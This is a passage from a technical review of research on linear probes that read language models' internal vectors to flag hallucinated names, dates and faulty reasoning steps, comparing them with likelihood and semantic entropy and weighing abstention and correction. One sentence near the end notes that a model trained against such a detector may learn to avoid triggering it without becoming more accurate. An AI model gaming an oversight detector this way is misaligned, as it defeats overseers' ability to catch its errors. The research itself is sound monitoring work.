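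Yan and colleagues chose such corrections without using correct answers, by making the three replies about equally common on a separate set of questions. Accuracy rose from 33.3 to 60.2 percent, but a probe trained on labelled examples reached 83.0 percent on the same test. Some of the remaining 23-point gap may come from that training rather than from information missing from the output. Still, the near-equality that Villuri and colleagues found at 8 billion parameters does not hold for every task.

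### What a reader could tell from the text

Another problem is that when a model writes freely, a probe may detect features of the answer that anyone could see. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and had two other language models judge them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the answer, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for a probe on the model's vectors. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to see.

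The way researchers label answers can add to the problem. Automatic keyword matching marked 15.7 percent of the conclusions correct, while strict judging accepted 5.5 percent. Keyword matches depend partly on surface features such as length, so a probe that detects those features will appear to predict correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects errors as well as sophisticated methods do.

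Response length doesn't explain every probe's success. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used probes to detect claims that a source document did not support. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, while the probe reached 0.894, or 0.881 when comparing only responses of similar length. But these probes read the vectors of a different model as it processed the finished text. The result shows that many errors can be detected from a capable model's vectors, but it doesn't show that the model that wrote the text represented those errors.

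In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's vectors or another model's. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the other model's vectors usually worked about as well. The models succeeded and failed on the same questions 75 to 80 percent of the time, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions were hard for both.

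The researchers therefore also looked at just the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own vectors now had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none on mathematics problems. This makes sense if the same calculations are hard for models of similar ability but the facts they have learned differ.

Comparing two answers to the same question is another way to control for difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied a probe to the vectors of a 2.6-billion-parameter model over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. On a second set of questions, the token probabilities combined with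 simple facts about each question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. But given a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time.

Kirin also trained another language model to predict success from the same 48 tokens of text, and it did about as well as the probe. The text of the early reasoning apparently contains signs of failure that a language model can learn to recognize. A probe may still find them with less compute, but its success does not prove that the information is missing from the text.

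Probes seem to have a clearer advantage when they predict what a model will do than when they predict whether its answer will be correct, which also depends on facts that the model may have wrong. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal vectors improved on features of the prompt by at most 3 percentage points when predicting correctness, but improved on the prompt's wording by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would decline to answer or invent something. The trivia experiment with Gemma fits this pattern, since a classifier that used only words and lengths predicted the model's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.564, far below the line-break probe.

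### Separate from likelihood but not from the output

These results conflict less once we distinguish two outputs that can disagree, the likelihood of an answer's words and the model's reply when asked whether the answer is correct. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2-2B. The model answers that a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" is a fairly unlikely way for it to complete "A poodle is a kind of", since people would more naturally write "dog". It also answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" is its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of".

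Across many such pairs of words and categories, the log-odds of the completion had a correlation of 0.76 with the log-odds of the reply "Yes". Among the correct pairs, the correlation was 0.55. For judgments about whether one word could replace another in a sentence, the correlations were 0.58 overall and 0.33 among the correct pairs. Asking the model for a verdict therefore provides a good deal of information that the likelihood of the words does not.

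The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found after an answer looks much like this verdict. The score of their line-break probe correlated only weakly with the log-probability of the answer (0.21 overall and 0.02 among wrong answers), but strongly with the difference between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N" (0.91). The evaluation is therefore largely independent of the answer's likelihood, but most of it appears in the output when the model is prompted for it. This result agrees with Villuri's account, and so does Gemma's strong tendency to reply Y. That tendency probably makes the model reply Y to wrong answers that its Y–N margin could help to identify.

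Gekhman's results leave more unsettled. P(True) did better than likelihood in every comparison, so asking the model about an answer brings out some of the hidden knowledge, but the probe did better still. One way to find out why would be to train the model's verdicts on the same labelled answers as the probe, then compare how well the two rank the answers to each question. If the probe still ranked them better, the vectors would contain usable information that is missing from even the trained verdicts.

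Rodriguez and colleagues regard disagreement between a model's yes-or-no verdicts and its likelihoods as a fault, and train models to rank the verdicts in the same order as the likelihoods. On the questions about categories, the correlation between the two rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the AUROC of the verdicts fell from 0.970 to 0.935. Greater consistency can therefore make verdicts less accurate and less useful for catching false statements that are likely as text.

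## Using internal signals to flag errors while a model writes

Linear probes can flag many false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing, with almost no extra computation. In long answers, they detect these errors much better than word probabilities do. The best-documented detector catches about 70 percent of false details but also flags 10 percent of true ones, making it too unreliable for most uses. Other experiments suggest probes are worst at catching errors about well-known subjects.

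A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model makes up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built detectors for five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The detectors use a model's internal vectors to flag hallucinations as it writes.

### From a vector to a flag

A live detector has to check text that the model hasn't finished. Obeso and colleagues therefore look for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than false claims. An entity takes up only a few tokens, so a detector can check it as soon as it appears, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

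Their basic detector is a linear probe that reads the residual stream about 95 percent of the way through the model (layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). For each token $i$, it estimates the probability $p_i$ that the token belongs to a false entity.

An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", a probe might give 0.05 to "born", 0.04 to "in", 0.12 to "20" and 0.81 to "02". The phrase then scores 0.81, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Averaging the scores would give about 0.26 and miss the error, because only the last token is wrong.

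The training loss reflects this:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} c_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

BCE is the loss that logistic regression uses. The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities, and $y$ is 1 for false entities and their tokens and 0 otherwise. The factor $c_i$ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for the rest, so that ordinary words don't dominate. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first. Later, it only has to give a high score to one token in each false entity and low scores to all the tokens in each true one.

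Earlier work found the strongest signal at the tokens that contain the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that finding those tokens requires the correct answer and often another language model, which makes the method impractical. Scoring every token avoids this problem but is harder. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower when they locate false tokens than when they judge a whole response.

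Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger detector with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. Adapters can make false entities easier to detect in the vectors, but they also change what the model writes. With no limit on these changes, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on exam questions fell from 70.9 to 63.4 percent, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36 percent of the time. Penalizing changes in the next-token probabilities prevented these losses. Exam accuracy was 71.2 percent, and the detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

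Running a probe takes very little time because the model has already computed the vectors. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the text.

### Labels from web searches

Labelling is the expensive part. Obeso and colleagues wrote prompts that ask for many specific details on subjects such as court cases, medical topics and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in the models' answers, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To be labelled "Supported", an entity had to be real and correct in its sentence. Each response cost about $0.70 to label, so labelling the roughly 22,000 long responses in the full training set cost around $15,000.

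The labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked the labels on 50 entities agreed with 84 percent of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, and the labelling caught 81 percent of these but wrongly marked 16 percent of the unchanged entities as false. At these rates, if 5 percent of 1,000 entities were wrong, the labelling would correctly mark about 40 as false and wrongly mark about 150. In the training data, a smaller share of the "false" labels should be mistaken, because the prompts were designed to produce many errors.

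The researchers also counted "Insufficient Information" as false, so a true but obscure detail that a web search can't confirm gets the same label as a fabricated one. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to detect obscurity.

### Semantic entropy

A detector can also work from the outputs alone. To measure semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

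$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. In the earlier example, six of ten answers about Australia's capital meant Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, so the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have a semantic entropy of 2.30. High entropy suggests the model is guessing. But like any measure of agreement, it misses errors the model repeats every time.

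Obeso and colleagues applied semantic entropy to long texts by cutting the text just before each entity and having the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 then compared each pair of continuations to check whether they meant the same thing. Ten continuations make 45 pairs, so a response with 60 entities requires 600 extra continuations and 2,700 comparisons, none of which a probe needs.

With the adapted method, entropy can also be high simply because a sentence has several correct continuations. A biography that breaks off at "She was born in" could continue with a year, a town or a country. These differ in meaning, so the entropy is high even if the model can state all three facts correctly. The probes may therefore do better in long texts partly because semantic entropy is poorly suited to the task.

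### Detection in long and short answers

The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematics questions. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
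| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

When the threshold is set to flag 10 percent of the true entities in long factual answers, the linear probe catches 65 percent of the false ones, the adapter version 72 percent, and perplexity 30 percent. In a model's own fluent text, the probes therefore detect many errors that likelihood misses.

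These scores cover only labelled entities, so false alarms on other words don't count. The trivia scores are also inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

Probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, with an AUROC less than 0.05 lower. When probes trained on trivia were tested on long answers, the loss was about 0.10, and adding more trivia examples didn't close the gap. A detector for long texts therefore seems to need long texts in its training data, even though trivia questions take much less work to label.

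Likelihood does better against probes when answers are short. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe 0.92. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with average token probability on 500 trivia questions in seven models. Probability did better in the five largest, which had 410 million to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it had an AUROC of 0.75 and the probe 0.67. The comparison somewhat favours probability, because the probability score used the whole answer, while each probe had only a few hundred training examples and read a single position no later than the first few tokens of the answer.

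Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. The replies had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models on up to 10,000 labelled sentences to reply correctly helped only marginally. This is some evidence that probes don't beat a model's verdicts merely because probes are trained on labelled examples, although the researchers acknowledge that a better training setup might have improved the verdicts.

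Probes trained on one model also detected false entities in text by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the one they achieved on text by the model they were trained on. So they mostly rely on information that isn't unique to the model writing the text. They may detect false details much as a well-informed reader would, or they may use clues in the visible text. The study did not compare them with a classifier that uses only surface features.

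Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used a small neural network instead of a linear probe on the same kind of data. At a 10 percent false alarm rate, detection rose only from 68.9 to 70.2 percent. This gain is uncertain because, for each probe, the paper reports identical values for AUROC and accuracy, which is probably a reporting mistake.

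### Errors that look like recall

Average scores hide large differences between kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues compared associated errors, which depend strongly on the subject's name, with errors that don't. For example, a model makes an associated error when it says that Obama was born in Chicago, but not when it says that someone named Brenda Johnston, about whom it has no information, was born in Portland.

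They trained a separate detector for each kind, on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested it on 200 of each. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Signal | LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors | LLaMA-3-8B, other errors | Mistral-7B, associated errors | Mistral-7B, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
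| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The popularity of a subject's Wikipedia page predicts invented answers almost as well as some probes do. This fits the researchers' view that the vectors mainly reflect recall. When the model has nothing to recall, its last-token vectors cluster together, so a probe can easily learn to recognize them. When it recalls a false association, the vectors vary as much as those for correct answers and overlap with them.

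The last-token probe still ranks associated errors somewhat better than chance, while the probability of the answer doesn't. So a little information about truth seems to remain, but not enough to flag these errors as the model writes.

Associated errors are most common for popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about most. For the least popular subjects, about 1 percent of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 94 percent were other errors. For the most popular subjects, the shares were 14 and 34 percent, so associated errors made up nearly a third of all mistakes. A detector that does well on obscure subjects may therefore do much worse on famous ones. Cheang and colleagues tested only single-fact completions, and Obeso and colleagues did not separate associated errors from other errors, so it is unclear how many of the false entities missed by Obeso and colleagues' probes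 are associated errors.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related split in 12 models, including two from the Qwen3 family that reason before answering. They blocked attention from the key words of each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether this changed a probe's prediction of whether the answer was correct. The prediction tended to change for popular subjects, which the models also got right more often. For obscure subjects it usually stayed the same, even when the researchers deleted the question and gave the model only its answer.

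If a probe's verdict doesn't depend on the question, it can't reflect whether the answer fits the question. It may reflect how familiar or specific the answer looks, which would help catch made-up answers but not a real city used in the wrong sentence. Sorting verdicts by whether they change with the question is only a rough test, because a verdict near the probe's threshold changes more easily than a confident one, even when both depend on the question equally.

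### Mistakes during reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so a detector has more time to act. They often reach an intermediate answer, then reconsider it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split these chains at words like "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model extract and grade the intermediate answer in each piece. They then trained probes on the reasoning model's last-layer vector at the end of each piece to predict whether its answer was right.

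Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Across six models, calibration errors were mostly below 0.1. But the probes did not transfer reliably. One trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.56 on the logic puzzles, and probes trained on easier problems had calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.28 on competition problems.

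Some of the signal appears before the intermediate answer does. A probe classified about 69 percent of the answers correctly halfway through a piece and 79 percent at the end. Roughly 77 percent of the intermediate answers in this set were right, so labeling every answer right would have been more accurate than the probe halfway through and nearly as accurate as the probe at the end.

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) checked every sentence of a chain of thought for hallucinations. Claude 4.5 labelled the more than 200,000 reasoning steps in their new dataset by whether each introduced something wrong or unsupported. For each step, they averaged its token vectors, giving later tokens more weight, and applied a probe to the result.

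| Model | Steps with an error | Lu's probe | Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Bürger's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 14% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The last three columns are AUROCs, and all the methods used the same labels. Bürger's method, which looks for a truth direction that works across affirmative and negated statements, did poorly. The signal that marks a bad reasoning step apparently differs from the one that separates simple true and false statements.

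With a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of a chain but more than 80 percent of those in the last third. Yet its AUROC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82 between the two. Errors are more common late in a chain, and the probe's scores probably rise as errors accumulate, so more errors cross the threshold even though the probe ranks steps less well. The low early detection rate is a drawback for a live detector, since early warnings would save the most work.

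### How many flags are right

A reader who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Neither AUROC nor the detection rate answers this, because the answer also depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share $r$ of entities is false, and a detector flags a share $d$ of the false ones and $f$ of the true ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

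Obeso's adapter probe has a $d$ of about 0.7 when $f$ is 0.1. For 1,000 entities, this gives:

| | 5% of entities false | 20% of entities false |
|---|---|---|
| False entities flagged | 35 | 140 |
| False entities missed | 15 | 60 |
| True entities flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 64% |

If three of the 60 entities in a response are false, the detector would typically flag two of them, along with about six true ones. As models become more accurate, a larger share of flags will be wrong even if the detector doesn't change.

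Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more false entities. Consider 1,000 entities, of which 50 are false. If a higher threshold lowered detection to 40 percent and false alarms to 1 percent, about 68 percent of flags would be correct, but the detector would miss 30 of the 50 false entities.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tests two probes on Gemma-3-12B. One marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. On text the model was writing in response to prompts chosen to elicit errors, with a threshold of 0.7, 85 percent of flags were right and the detector caught 56 percent of false claims. If 30 percent of the claims were false, for instance, the detector would have flagged about 4 percent of the true ones, which is its false-alarm rate. At the same detection and false-alarm rates,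 about 41 percent of flags would be right in text where only 5 percent of claims are false.

### What a system can do with a flag

The simplest response is to highlight the doubtful words for the reader. Obeso and colleagues display their scores this way, but none of these studies tests whether highlights help people catch errors. Readers might soon ignore the highlights, since there are three false flags for every correct one.

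Another response is to abstain. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" whenever any token scored above 0.5. Their results for three of the five models work out as follows per 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
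| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

The 70B model gave 83 percent fewer wrong answers but also 55 percent fewer right ones. This trade-off could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Obeso and colleagues consider it impractical for ordinary users, who expect answers to be both accurate and helpful.

A system could also abstain before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues found that probes give a weak signal at that point, with AUROCs of 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 in a smaller model. Probes still have an advantage here, because output probabilities can't score an answer that doesn't exist yet.

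Training the model itself to decline questions is an alternative to using a separate detector, but it has the same problem with associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions for which it had invented answers. It then refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 percent of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate on new questions that led to such errors to only 33 percent.

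A flag could also trigger a web search. None of these studies tests this, but Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, examined how added text affects answers. They gave three models questions with no added text, with a correct passage or with a misleading one, and sampled 15 answers each time. Correct passages made the models much more accurate. Misleading ones often made them consistently wrong, while their token-level uncertainty stayed low. A search therefore helps if it finds good sources, but the model's output probabilities may not reveal errors caused by bad ones.

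A probe can be used to decide when a reasoning model should stop early. Zhang and colleagues ended a chain of thought as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85 percent chance of being right. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the number of tokens by 24 percent, and accuracy barely changed, from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. Without the early stop, the model used tokens to recheck answers that the probe already rated as likely to be right.

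The most ambitious response to a flagged error is to revise the text. Changing the vectors directly has not worked well so far. Roy and colleagues pushed each model's vectors along the direction their probe had found, at six strengths, and corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might do better.

Prasad and colleagues had more success by asking the model to reconsider. When their detector flags a claim, they give the model the claim again in a separate prompt, and the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. They trained Gemma for this task, using further probes to reward good retractions and corrections. Of the false claims that the detector caught, the model corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled the other 42 percent. The detector caught only 56 percent of false claims, so the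 model corrected or properly retracted about a third of all false claims.

The system reduced false claims by 58 percent compared with the original model. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with and 13 from the corrections. The remaining 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote, which apparently led it to make fewer errors afterwards. Claims per response fell only from about 64 to 59, so the reduction did not come mainly from making fewer claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. Repeated corrections also occasionally made the text break down.

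Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, because the model may learn to avoid setting it off without becoming more accurate.

None of these studies documents a live probe for factual errors in a commercial product. Obeso and colleagues say their detectors are not reliable enough for that use. Only the developers of a closed model could add such a probe, because it needs access to the model's internal vectors.
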